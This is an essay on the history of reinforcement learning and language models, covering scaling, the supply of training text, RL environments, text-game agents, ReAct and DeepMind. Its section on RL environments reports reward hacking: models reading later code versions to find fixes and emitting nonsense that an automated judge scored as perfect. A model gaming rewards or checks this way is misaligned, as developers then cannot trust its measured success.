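In March 2019, a month before OpenAI Five beat the Dota champions, Richard Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that supporters of both approaches could quote. Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The cost of computing falls exponentially, but researchers tend to treat it as fixed and try to improve their systems by adding human knowledge. This helps for a while, until a simpler method with more computing power overtakes those systems. In chess, one of his examples, brute-force search on specialised hardware beat programs built on expert knowledge of the game, as Econlib's *learning the bitter lesson in 2026* recounts.

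Researchers working on games had good reason to see Sutton's essay as support for their approach. He had helped found their field, and he named search and learning, the two ingredients of AlphaZero, as methods that keep improving with more computation. Matuschak's notes on the essay, *Rich Sutton*, give RL as an example of such a method. AlphaZero had also learned without the human games used to train the first AlphaGo.

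The language researchers' claim was nearly as good. GPT-3 had no hand-written grammar and no separate design for each task, and it improved mainly because OpenAI gave it more compute and text. In this respect it fit Sutton's advice better than OpenAI Five, which had relied on hand-written rewards. Sutton's essay is chiefly a warning against researchers building their own understanding into a system by hand, and nobody had done that with the web text GPT-3 learned from. That text is full of human knowledge, though, and whether learning from it counts as relying on human knowledge is a fair question. Sutton's plan for agents that learn from their own experience suggests he would now say it does.

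Both methods used computation well, so the essay gave no way to predict which would produce a general system first. Sutton expects the extra computing power to arrive "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project", which is a reason for a laboratory to favour methods that scale. But he gives no rate of return that a laboratory could use to estimate how much improvement next year's budget will buy.

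DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks how far the lesson applies beyond problems that suit search and learning, and what researchers should do when GPT-style models reach diminishing returns. For language, part of the answer is that the scaling laws already predict diminishing returns. In the worked example, ten times the compute lowered the loss by 0.26. A second tenfold increase would lower it by only about 0.18 and would require 200 billion tokens of text.

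## Abundant text, scarce environments and rewards

The scaling laws let a laboratory calculate how much text its next model would need. For years it could collect that text online, because people had already written it for other purposes. Game-playing agents, by contrast, needed simulators and scoring rules that somebody had to build.

### The supply of text

GPT-1's 7,000 books come to just under a billion tokens if an average book has 100,000 words. GPT-2's 40 gigabytes are about 10 billion tokens, at four bytes each. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion and Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion. Many leading laboratories no longer publish their token counts, but *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, an online table of training runs, lists 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and about 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, both from 2025. The largest known training sets grew more than 40,000-fold in seven years.

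*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, since updated) estimates that a developer can use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. In one experiment it cites, researchers filtered a web archive down to a fifth of its size, then got the best results by discarding half of what remained. The main drawback of filtering is the amount of text it discards. Paying people to write new text would cost far more than filtering. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

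One study estimates that the indexed web, the pages a search engine can find, contains about 510 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be anywhere from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Removing poor text reduces this supply, but training on the good text several times makes up for most of the loss, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary by the research group behind the study, gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

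Villalobos and colleagues expect a single training run to use the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. The date moves about a year earlier if developers train small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run. The AI Index for 2026 still cites the 2026 to 2032 range, according to Data Stewards' *AI summer, data winter*. As a rough check, Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion training tokens are about a tenth of the stock. If training sets keep growing about 2.4 times a year, as they have so far, they would reach the limit in late 2027.

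Text will run short because the supply of web text grows by only about 3% a year, while the compute spent on pretraining quadruples, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). Under Hoffmann's rule, four times the compute calls for twice the text. Developers can reuse text, but *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, and the benefit of further passes then fell quickly. Stronger safeguards against memorising can help. When models were restricted to 200 million tokens in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the most oversized ones did best with a penalty on large weights 30 times the usual strength.

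Labs can also train models on text that models write. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues found the evidence for such text mixed, and most promising in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the output. Elsewhere the text tends to lack variety. Karpathy told Patel that ChatGPT knows only about three jokes, and that a model trained for too long on its own output gets worse even when each sample looks fine. A lab that runs short of human writing for its language models therefore needs a reliable automatic check, as game researchers did from the start.

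### What one environment requires

Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use RL environments for language models. One of their examples is a copy of Excel in which a model has to build a table of revenue by region. It needs four things:

- **A simulator.** The copy must respond to each action as the real program would, and return to the same starting point for every attempt.
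- **A task.** Someone writes the instruction and supplies the raw sales data. The task must be hard enough to teach something, but a model that never succeeds learns nothing either.
- **A reward check.** A program compares the finished table with a reference answer. It should accept every correct table, including one with a different layout.
- **Defence against shortcuts.** If the model can find the reference answer, training will reward it for copying.

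The interviewees' most consistent worry was that models would take shortcuts. In some coding tasks, a model must fix a bug in an old version of a program, and models have found the answer by opening later versions that already contained the fix. Using a second language model as the judge creates other loopholes. Karpathy described a training run in which a model's rewards on math problems suddenly became perfect. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge happened to give full marks. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but he expects other nonsense to work.

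Designers of commercial games have already built most of these parts, including a world, a goal and usually a score. This made games the easiest environments to collect, but a collection of them covered only what people design for fun. Only a hundred of Universe's thousand environments had usable rewards, and adding scores to the other nine hundred would mostly have trained agents in more steering, aiming and jumping. An expense claim, by contrast, has no on-screen score. A colleague decides whether it is right, using rules that may differ between offices.

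Ordinary work produces a lot of writing, including manuals, contracts, computer code and questions from people who got stuck. A large sample of the web therefore touches on thousands of occupations without anyone simulating them. Clark was right that agents needed environments more than static datasets, but the shortage of environments also gave laboratories a reason to start with text.

### How much one reward can teach

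A model trained to predict each token of a person's 1,000-token solution to a mathematics problem gets 1,000 training targets. If the model instead writes a solution of that length and a program checks only the final answer, the only training signal is a single pass or fail.

Information theory puts a limit on what that result can convey. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so rarer events carry more. If the model succeeds with probability p, a pass carries −log₂ p bits and a fail carries −log₂(1 − p). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the binary entropy,

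H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

The slope of this function is log₂((1 − p)/p), which is zero only at p = ½. There H = ½ + ½ = 1, so one pass-or-fail result can never carry more than one bit on average. It usually carries less:

| Chance of success | Average information per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 bits |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00002 bits |

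A success with a 1 in 1,000 chance provides about 10 bits of information, but the average per attempt is low because the other 999 attempts fail as expected and provide almost none. The formula treats success and failure symmetrically, so a task the model nearly always passes is just as uninformative.

Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that one token of text carries up to 16 bits of information for an untrained model and about 3 bits for most of training, once the model can guess much of what comes next. At 3 bits per token, a 1,000-token human solution provides about 3,000 bits, while a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one. If the model succeeds only 1 time in 100, the reward carries even less information on average, and the ratio is about 37,000 to 1. The ratio grows with the length of the task,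 since a model that writes a million tokens before it is checked still gets at most one bit.

These are upper limits on what a model could learn. Patel calculated that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, can store only about 0.07 bits per token in its weights. At that rate, it could keep about 70 bits from 1,000 tokens, which is far fewer than 3,000 bits but still many more than one.

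Success rates matter because common training methods compare several attempts at the same task. If every attempt fails, the method has no better attempt to reinforce. Barber and Denain report that developers want a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including a success if the success rate is 2%, but only a 6% chance if the rate is 0.1%. Pretraining raises the success rate before RL begins, whereas an agent pressing keys at random in Universe had no way to raise its rate beforehand.

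### Bits about the goal

The number of bits doesn't measure how useful the information is. Most of the 3,000 bits in the human solution concern wording, such as whether the writer put "hence" or "therefore". If the model already knows two approaches to the problem and one of them usually fails, a single bit about which one worked may be more useful than all the bits about wording.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) builds on this point to explain why RL often improves a language model within a few hundred training steps, and sometimes within ten. A reward measures success at the task directly, while next-token training improves success only as a by-product of predicting everything else. The essay's best evidence is that next-token training on a model's own successful solutions works less well than RL, even though it gets far more targets from the same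 text. The essay is presented as speculative and reports no experiments of its own, but the comparison does suggest that the number of bits is a poor guide to how useful they are for training.

It also explains why the same method struggled in Atari. A pretrained model needs only a small, specific change, so a few bits can be enough. The Atari agent had to learn to see, to control the game and to plan from reward alone. The essay goes too far, though, in claiming that larger networks were of little use in the older kind of RL because rewards supplied too little information to fill them. Hilton's and Zheng's studies both found gains from larger networks as compute grew.

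Ord also accepts that some bits are worth more than others, and thinks the shortage of information in RL rewards mainly reduces breadth. He argues that RL can take one skill beyond human level but brings little improvement in subjects it doesn't train. He recalls that DeepMind hoped its Atari system would apply what it learned in one game to others, but found that training on one game usually hindered it in another. This fits his explanation, although training in a very narrow environment could produce the same result no matter how much information each reward carried.

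### The cake, the straw and the replies

The argument was well known while the game projects were under way. In December 2016, the same week OpenAI released Universe, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, told the field's largest conference that if intelligence were a cake, unsupervised learning would be the cake itself, supervised learning the icing and RL the cherry. He was comparing how much information each method gives a machine to learn from. He estimated that a machine gets millions of bits per sample when it predicts missing parts of its input, such as the next frames of a video, compared with ten to ten thousand bits from a human label and a few bits once in a while from a reward.

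Karpathy made a similar complaint in 2025, describing RL as "sucking supervision through a straw". He also objected that policy gradients assign credit crudely, because they reinforce every step of a successful attempt, including any wrong turns before the model recovered. A person would review the work and decide which parts had helped.

RL researchers had several ways to get more training signal from each episode. The simplest was to reward progress along the way. OpenAI Five, for example, earned rewards for gold and kills. An agent can also learn a model of its environment by predicting the next observation, which gives it a target at every step, much as text does for a language model. Agents can also make their own tasks. In 2017 OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot arm to push a block to a chosen spot. When it missed, they also stored the attempt as a successful push to the spot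 where the block ended up. AlphaZero's network learned from the final result and from the moves its search suggested at every turn.

These methods answer much of LeCun's objection about efficiency, but they don't solve the problem of coverage, since an agent that predicts every frame of Pong has still learned only about Pong. Some are also hard to use outside games. Any place a block stops on a table can be treated as the goal, but an incorrect tax return isn't a correct answer to some other useful task. Giving partial credit for written work requires a judge of unfinished reasoning, and Karpathy thinks models learn to fool such judges if training continues for long. Ord notes that replacing pass or fail with a finely graded score could raise the ceiling to 32 bits per episode, but doubts that a model could use more than a few of those bits.

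### The trade in environments

Once laboratories began using large amounts of RL to improve language models, they needed environments again, which they could now buy. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*, Karpathy described the main challenge as building a large, varied and high-quality set of environments, much as earlier developers had assembled text.

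Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta build environments in-house and also use outside suppliers. One supplier, Mechanize, focuses on a few detailed environments for tasks such as coding and has offered engineers up to $500,000 a year. Prime Intellect runs an open collection for smaller developers and sells the computing power to use it. Companies that used to sell human-labelled data, such as Surge and Mercor, have also entered the market, and one founder told Barber and Denain that their main advantage was having enough people to staff a project quickly.

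Barber and Denain collected some typical prices:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with its reward check | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the ordinary price |

Laboratories have little reason to economise on tasks if training on each one costs more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 for one task in one training run. Using the task in five runs costs $2,400. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and the result depends heavily on the assumed token price. The general point holds at lower prices too, because a faulty task wastes compute as well as the money spent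 on the task.

Estimates of total spending differ widely. In September 2025 *The Information* reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic was the largest buyer of coding and computer-use environments but was spending only tens of millions of dollars a year, an amount likely to grow three to five times into 2026. The first figure describes a plan under discussion and the second describes existing contracts, so both could be right, but the $1 billion is poor evidence of what anyone has paid. That sum would buy a million tasks at $1,000 each, but it would still be small next to the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

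Demand for environments began with mathematics and coding, where answers are easiest to check, and has spread to office work such as updating customer records and filing reports. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but that the skills they teach don't transfer as well to other abilities, which is a milder form of the problem with games. Suppliers also struggle to maintain quality as they grow. Interviewees said experts are fairly easy to find, but someone has to check their work and make sure they aren't getting a language model to do it. One researcher complained of many useless, buggy website copies that developers had produced quickly with AI.

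Developers are trying to automate more of the process. Will Brown's talk on Prime Intellect's methods, *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (2026), discusses using language models as judges, marking criteria drawn from searches, simulated tools, and rewards based on real code changes. Code suits this approach because a programmer's past change provides a task, a reference solution and often a set of tests, while most office work leaves no such record. Automatic generators can also produce impossible tasks, and when a model fails every attempt, the failures don't show whether the task is hard or broken. One founder checks for this by having another person solve the task without seeing the answer.

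## Agents that read and write, from text games to web tasks, 2017 to 2023

RL researchers were building environments that included language long before laboratories began buying environments for language models. An agent that understood instructions could attempt a new task described in a sentence, without researchers having to program a new reward. The early agents had to learn language from scratch, through the same trial and error they used to learn to move.

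### Learning words in a simulated world

DeepMind's founders believed that words get their meaning from perception and action. *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (Hermann, Hill and colleagues, 2017), co-authored by Hassabis, tested this idea. The agent stood in a simulated room in DeepMind Lab with two objects and received a one-word instruction that fitted only one of them. The 59 instruction words named shapes, colours, patterns, and relative sizes and shades. The agent received a reward of 1 for picking the right object and −1 for picking the wrong one.

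The agent learned nothing from reward alone in millions of episodes. It began to learn when the researchers added prediction tasks, such as predicting its next view after an action, or the words of the instruction from what it could see. So even in an experiment on grounding, much of the learning came from prediction.

After learning colours, shapes and about 90% of their combinations, the agent could follow instructions that used the remaining combinations. It applied "larger" and "smaller" to new shapes almost perfectly, but was less reliable at applying "lighter" and "darker" to new colours. It also learned new words faster once it knew some. But to learn to fetch an object from a particular room, it needed four increasingly hard lessons.

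*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) measured how much training such learning takes. Its agent moves through a grid of rooms containing coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors, following instructions built from about 30 English words. These words can form 2.48 × 10^19 different instructions. To succeed 99% of the time at going to a named object in a single room, the agent needed between 148,000 and 194,000 demonstrations from a programmed teacher, or about a million episodes of RL. To put one object next to another with the same success rate, it needed at least 244,000 demonstrations or 2.2 million episodes.

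On the hardest level, which combines all the skills, a million demonstrations produced a success rate of 77%. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) raised this to 90.4% with small changes to the network, and made RL up to three times as efficient. That was still far short of the improvement of at least a thousandfold that the original researchers had called for to make human teaching feasible.

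Earlier practice helped only sometimes. Agents that had learned to go to named objects needed less than half as many demonstrations to learn to pick up objects described by their location as agents without that practice. But agents that had practiced in a maze with a single object, where they could ignore the instruction, were slower to learn to find named objects in a maze.

### Text adventures

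In a text adventure, the player reads a description of a place, types a command and reads what happens, so an agent can play without having to process images. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) introduced a program that generates such games for training agents. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Jericho, which lets agents play games written for people, including Zork I.

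Zork begins in a field beside a white house. The table shows the opening moves of an agent that Hausknecht and colleagues trained with Q-learning. The agent received a list of the commands that would have an effect and estimated the return from each.

| Command chosen | Result | Commands on the list | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| open mailbox | A leaflet is inside | 4 | 15.8 |
| take leaflet | The player now carries it | 5 | 17.5 |
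| south | The player reaches the side of the house | 6 | 19.6 |
| east | A window at the back is slightly open | 4 | 22.1 |

The agent's next command was to open the window. The first three commands earned no points, but its estimates rose as it got closer to places where it had scored before.

Without the list, the agent would have faced an enormous choice. A game that recognises 700 words allows

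700 × 700 × 700 × 700 = 700⁴ ≈ 240 billion

four-word commands. Hausknecht and colleagues suggest that the game might understand 100 million of these, and that perhaps a hundred would change anything at a given moment. A random command would then work about once in 2.4 billion attempts. Jericho can narrow the choice with around 200 sentence patterns, such as "put … in …", each with at most two blanks. That leaves 200 × 700², or 98 million commands, of which about one in a million works.

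Rewards are also rare. Even a perfect player of Zork scores only about once every nine commands. With five useful commands available at each turn, there are 5⁹, or nearly two million, ways to play nine turns. Several of them may lead to the same reward, so the odds of finding it are better than one in two million, but an untrained agent gets no signal about which ones are promising. A person who finds a locked chest knows to look for a key, while an agent that starts with no knowledge has no reason to prefer that to any other command.

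The agent with the list, trained separately on each of 32 games, earned an average of 10.7% of the available points. NAIL, a program with hand-written rules and no training on the individual games, earned 4.9%, and an agent that chose at random from a few standard commands earned 1.8%. On Zork, the trained agent scored 32.6 out of 350 after 1.6 million moves. It could not have finished, because each game stopped after 100 valid commands and a full solution takes about 400. The larger obstacle was the underground area, where agents met darkness, mazes and fights and soon stalled.

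Having the list of valid commands was itself a large advantage. In TextWorld's treasure hunts, an agent must find one of two objects and loses a point for taking the wrong one. Two earlier game-playing programs averaged over 0.7 points on the easiest hunts but less than 0.1 on those with ten or more rooms. On the same hunts, an agent that picked at random from the valid commands averaged between 0.2 and 0.4.

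### A language model suggests, RL chooses

Jericho lists the valid commands by trying combinations of verbs and objects and checking whether each changes the game's internal state, a check that is impossible in most real tasks. Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Keep CALM and Explore*, replaced this list with suggestions from a language model. They further trained a small version of GPT-2, with 117 million weights, on 426 transcripts of people playing text adventures, excluding the games used for testing.

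At each turn, a model called CALM suggested 30 commands, and a separate network learned from the score which to choose. In Zork's living room, which has a rug on the floor and a door nailed shut, CALM's suggestions included "move rug", which uncovers a trapdoor. Randomly combining words from the game's vocabulary produced commands like "eat troll with egg". The researchers kept CALM's weights fixed during RL so that it would not lose its general knowledge by adapting to one game.

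| Agent | Receives the valid commands | Average share of points, 28 games | Zork I score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIL | No | 5.6% | 10.3 |
| RL with suggestions based on word-pair counts | No | 5.5% | 24.8 |
| RL with CALM | No | 9.4% | 30.4 |
| KG-A2C, another RL agent | Yes | 10.8% | 34.0 |
| Hausknecht's Q-learning agent | Yes | 13.0% | 32.6 |

With CALM, the RL agent performed nearly as well as the two agents that received the valid commands, and it beat both on eight games. Yao and colleagues think CALM helped by leaving out valid commands that nobody would bother to try, such as throwing an egg at a sword.

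Removing parts of the system showed what each contributed. When the network learned from the transcripts without pretraining on web text, the average score fell from 9.4% to 6.8%. When the system chose among CALM's suggestions at random, it fell to 1.8%. GPT-2 without the transcripts could not produce commands the games understood. A list of sensible commands was therefore of little use without RL to learn which ones scored. These comparisons rest on one training run per game, so small differences mean little, but the drop to 1.8% is too large to dismiss.

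The RL agent also did not always learn to repeat the best episode it found in a game. If it had done so in every game, its average would have been 14.7%, higher than that of any agent in the table.

### From text to a house

In *ALFWorld*, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) tested whether skills learned in text would work in a three-dimensional simulated house. They built text versions of the simulator's household tasks, such as heating an object in a microwave and putting it somewhere. An agent, BUTLER, learned the tasks in text by imitating an expert program. In the simulated house, an image-recognition system described each view in words, BUTLER wrote a command such as "put mug 1 on desk 2", and a controller turned the command into movements.

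In text, BUTLER completed 40% of tasks in familiar rooms and 35% in new ones. In the simulated house, it completed 19% and 10%. With perfect vision and movement, it would have completed 37% and 26%, which suggests that much of the loss came from errors in seeing and moving rather than in choosing what to do. The text figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of eight training runs.

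Training in text was seven times faster than training in the simulated house, and it produced a better agent. BUTLER also benefited from practising in the game, where it could learn to recover from its own mistakes. An identical agent trained for the same number of episodes on a fixed set of recorded demonstrations completed only 6% of tasks in familiar rooms of the house and 5% in new ones. However, BUTLER had learned from goals that a program had written to a set pattern. When people worded the goals themselves, its success rate in the house fell to 8% in familiar rooms and 3% in new ones. Pretraining offered a way round this problem because ordinary writing contains the same request phrased in many ways.

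*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) describes SayCan, which used a large language model to direct a real robot. The robot had a set of skills, each with a short description. The language model scored how useful each skill would be for the request, and a value function, a learned estimate of future reward, scored how likely the skill was to work in the robot's situation. If someone asked for help with a spilled drink, the language model might favour picking up a sponge, but the value function would give that skill a low score if no sponge was in reach. The robot performed better when the researchers switched to a better language model, even though its physical skills stayed the same. How the robot's experience could improve the language model in return remained an open question.

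### ReAct

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, did without task-specific training altogether. They gave PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights, one or two worked examples in the prompt and had it write its own commands. Their main change was to let the model write thoughts between commands. In their notation, an agent with a set of actions A gets the larger set

Â = A ∪ L

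where L is the set of everything it could write in ordinary language. A thought changes nothing in the environment and brings back no observation. It simply becomes part of the text that the model reads before its next step.

One of their examples from ALFWorld involves a pepper shaker. A simplified trace for putting it in a drawer might go as follows:

1. **Thought.** The model writes that it must first find the pepper shaker, which is probably in a cabinet or on a countertop, and then put it in the drawer.
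2. **Action and observation.** It goes to a cabinet, and the game reports only a vase.
3. **Action and observation.** It goes to a countertop, where the game lists a pepper shaker, and takes it.
4. **Thought.** It notes that it has the pepper shaker and now needs the drawer.
5. **Action and observation.** It goes to the drawer, finds it closed, opens it and puts the pepper shaker inside.

Without thoughts, the same model kept trying to take the pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain it.

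The ReAct paper also reports results on WebShop, a simulated shopping site that sets tasks in the tradition of Mini World of Bits. The rival systems had learned by imitation or RL from between a thousand and a hundred thousand tasks. ReAct's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than theirs on ALFWorld and 10 points higher on WebShop. PaLM was a vastly larger network and its pretraining was expensive, so these results don't compare learning methods at equal cost. But the same pretrained model could attempt both tasks and also answer questions using Wikipedia.

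Thoughts may have contributed less to ReAct's performance than Yao and colleagues claimed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the ALFWorld results to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the test tasks, and finds that changes as small as using synonyms in the examples could affect performance. ALFWorld has only six types of task, so a worked example can serve almost as a template. This weakens the claim that alternating thoughts with actions improves planning, but PaLM still needed only one or two examples, whereas earlier agents needed thousands of tasks.

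### What reading and acting each contributed

Pretraining supplied most of what earlier agents had struggled to learn from reward, including word meanings, where household objects are usually kept and the steps of ordinary tasks. Model size also mattered. In ReAct's question-answering tests, versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion weights did worse with ReAct prompts than with simpler ones until they were fine-tuned on 3,000 successful traces.

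Interaction supplied facts about the situation at hand, but it did not make PaLM a better reasoner. When the model reasoned about questions without looking anything up, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures examined. With access to Wikipedia, they accounted for none, but reasoning errors rose from 16% of failures to 47%, partly because the model sometimes got stuck repeating the same reasoning steps and searches.

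ReAct's agent, like GPT-3 when prompted with examples, kept nothing it learned from one task to the next. CALM's agent learned from the game score which of many sensible commands were worth choosing, which suggests what ReAct's agent was missing. Yao and colleagues proposed combining ReAct with RL as a next step.

### Text adventures as a test of current models

Researchers now use text adventures to test general language models that have had no special training on these games, as in the benchmark *TextQuests* (2025). *Playing With AI* (2026) used a script to connect recent chat models, including Gemini 3 with its reasoning mode on, to Zork I. The shortest prompt said only that the model was playing Zork and should reply with valid commands. The models could not restart, but they could give up if they judged that they were stuck.

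*Playing With AI* presents Zork as a test of problem-solving rather than memory, but accepts that the training data may include walkthroughs. This is a serious problem for such a famous game, because a high score could come from recalling a published solution. A low score would therefore be more informative than a high one.

Generated games reduce this problem, since nobody has published a solution to a map that a program has just made. *BALROG* (2024) tests language models on three types of TextWorld game, varying the number of rooms and obstacles. It also includes Crafter, a graphical survival game. Of the seven models that played Crafter from images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now two years old, had the best average, 37% of the possible progress. Its average fell to 25% when the game used three-dimensional textures.

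## DeepMind's turn to language models, 2020 to 2023

DeepMind, the laboratory most committed to agents, was slow to take up language models. When OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, DeepMind was training agents in simulated 3D worlds and working on AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold won the field's main competition in November 2020. By July 2022 it had predicted the structures of nearly all known proteins, according to Big Technology's *Can Demis Hassabis Save Google?* (2024).

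In July 2021 DeepMind presented XLand, a simulated playground that generated games automatically. Agents trained on many of these games could attempt new ones without further training. XLand came closer than Universe to what OpenAI had wanted in 2016, because every game had a reward. But the agents learned only to move around and handle simple objects in one kind of world.

### Reward is enough

A year after GPT-3, David Silver, who had led the AlphaGo project, and three other RL researchers, including Sutton, restated the case for agents in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). DeepMind's founders had measured intelligence by reward. *Reward is enough* went further and proposed that maximising reward could produce intelligence. For example, to get as much food as possible through the winter, a squirrel has to recognise nuts and remember where it buried them, so a single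 goal calls for both perception and memory. Silver and colleagues made the same claim for language, social intelligence and generalisation. They also hypothesised that powerful RL agents "could constitute a solution to artificial general intelligence" (quoted in Wang's review of the paper).

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) objected to the assumption that a single number can serve as the reward. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) denied that reward maximisation explains knowledge, language and several other abilities.

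The hypothesis also puts no limit on how much experience an agent may need, so reward might be enough in principle and still be a very slow way to learn English. In 2017, DeepMind's own agent had failed to learn one-word instructions from reward alone after millions of episodes.

### Gopher, Chinchilla, Flamingo and Sparrow

By the time *Reward is enough* appeared, DeepMind was already preparing large language models. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, December 2021) described six of them, ranging from 44 million weights to Gopher's 280 billion. DeepMind trained each on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books, news and code. Gopher beat the best earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks that allowed a comparison.

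Gopher's gains were uneven. On multiple-choice questions about high-school American history, it scored 78.9%, against 52.9% for the best earlier language model. On high-school mathematics it scored 23.7%, slightly worse than guessing among four answers. Rae and colleagues found that model size helped most with reading comprehension and fact-checking, and less with logic and mathematics.

In early 2022, DeepMind introduced Chinchilla, which did better than Gopher with a quarter as many parameters, trained on far more text. DeepMind then built two quite different systems on Chinchilla.

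*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) extended Chinchilla to take in pictures and video. The researchers froze the weights of Chinchilla and a trained vision model, then inserted new layers into Chinchilla to bring in visual information. Each new layer multiplies its output by tanh(α), where α is a learned number that starts at 0. Because tanh(0) is 0, the combined system initially behaves exactly like the original language model, and visual information enters only as training moves α away from 0. The system was still trained to predict the next token of text, on data that included 43 million web pages with the pictures in their original places, along with captioned images and short videos.

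Flamingo, with 80 billion weights, could learn a visual task from examples in its prompt, as GPT-3 did with text. With 32 examples, it beat the best fine-tuned systems on 6 of 16 benchmarks. On picture questions that require outside knowledge, it scored 57.8%, against 54.4% for a system fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples. On another set of picture questions, it scored 67.6%, against 80.2% for the best system, which was trained on 444,000 examples.

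In September 2022, DeepMind presented the chatbot Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022). The researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla with RL, using rewards from models that predicted human judgements. People picked the best of several replies and tried to trick Sparrow into breaking one of 23 rules, such as not claiming to have feelings. They succeeded in 8% of attempts. Sparrow could search Google and show its evidence, which supported its factual answers 78% of the time. Glaese and colleagues warned that their training could make some social biases worse. The learning algorithm was A2C, which DeepMind researchers had published in 2016 and tested largely on games, so some of the laboratory's expertise in agents carried over directly to language models.

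### How late DeepMind was

People who had worked at DeepMind told Big Technology that the lab had not taken generative models, such as language models, seriously enough. Big Technology suggested that these models may have seemed too far from RL and from Hassabis's plan for AGI. Hassabis replied that DeepMind had always had "amazing frontier work" on self-supervised learning, the kind of training that language models use. He conceded only that it could have pursued engineering and scaling "harder and earlier".

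His reply holds up fairly well for research after 2020. Chinchilla corrected OpenAI's advice on how to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text, and Flamingo appeared almost a year before OpenAI announced GPT-4, which also accepts images. The insiders have the better case for the years before 2020, since DeepMind had published nothing comparable to GPT-2. A *Book review* of Mallaby's history quotes his account of Hassabis and his colleagues disparaging OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". The reviewer concludes that DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019.

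That judgement is a little harsh, because Kaplan's laws came out only in January 2020. Many other researchers had the same doubts. Tejas Kulkarni, a former DeepMind researcher, told Big Technology that the field as a whole did not respect generative models at the time, and that somebody had to make the opposite bet. According to *Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), even GPT-3 met with "remarkably little interest from researchers".

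DeepMind was more clearly late in scale. The Gopher paper appeared 19 months after GPT-3's, and Gopher used only about 1.6 times as much training compute, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. Gopher's training data date from November 2020, six months after GPT-3, so DeepMind's delay in starting was shorter than its delay in publishing.

To save memory, DeepMind stored Gopher's weights in a low-precision number format. Many training updates were so small that rounding erased them, and parts of the network stopped learning for long stretches. Rae and colleagues later found that keeping a more precise copy of the weights for the updates solved the problem.

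Google Brain, the company's other AI laboratory, had invented the transformer, but Brain and DeepMind did not work well together. A former DeepMind engineer told Big Technology about getting into trouble for writing a paper with someone at Brain.

The delay in products had different causes. DeepMind had a working chatbot, Sparrow, two months before ChatGPT, and Google had LaMDA, which it had used internally but never released. Glaese and colleagues wrote that Sparrow's rules needed to be expanded substantially before real-world use. Google also had a search business to protect, and Big Technology describes its product organisation as extremely hesitant to make changes that might upset that business. ChatGPT's success is therefore weak evidence that DeepMind's researchers didn't know how to build something similar.

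### The merger and Gemini

ChatGPT set off a "code red" at Google. In April 2023 the company merged DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge. Large language models need so much computing power that dividing it between two laboratories would have held both back. Hassabis also told Big Technology that research and products had begun to converge, because a reliable science assistant and a reliable chatbot both need a model that doesn't invent facts.

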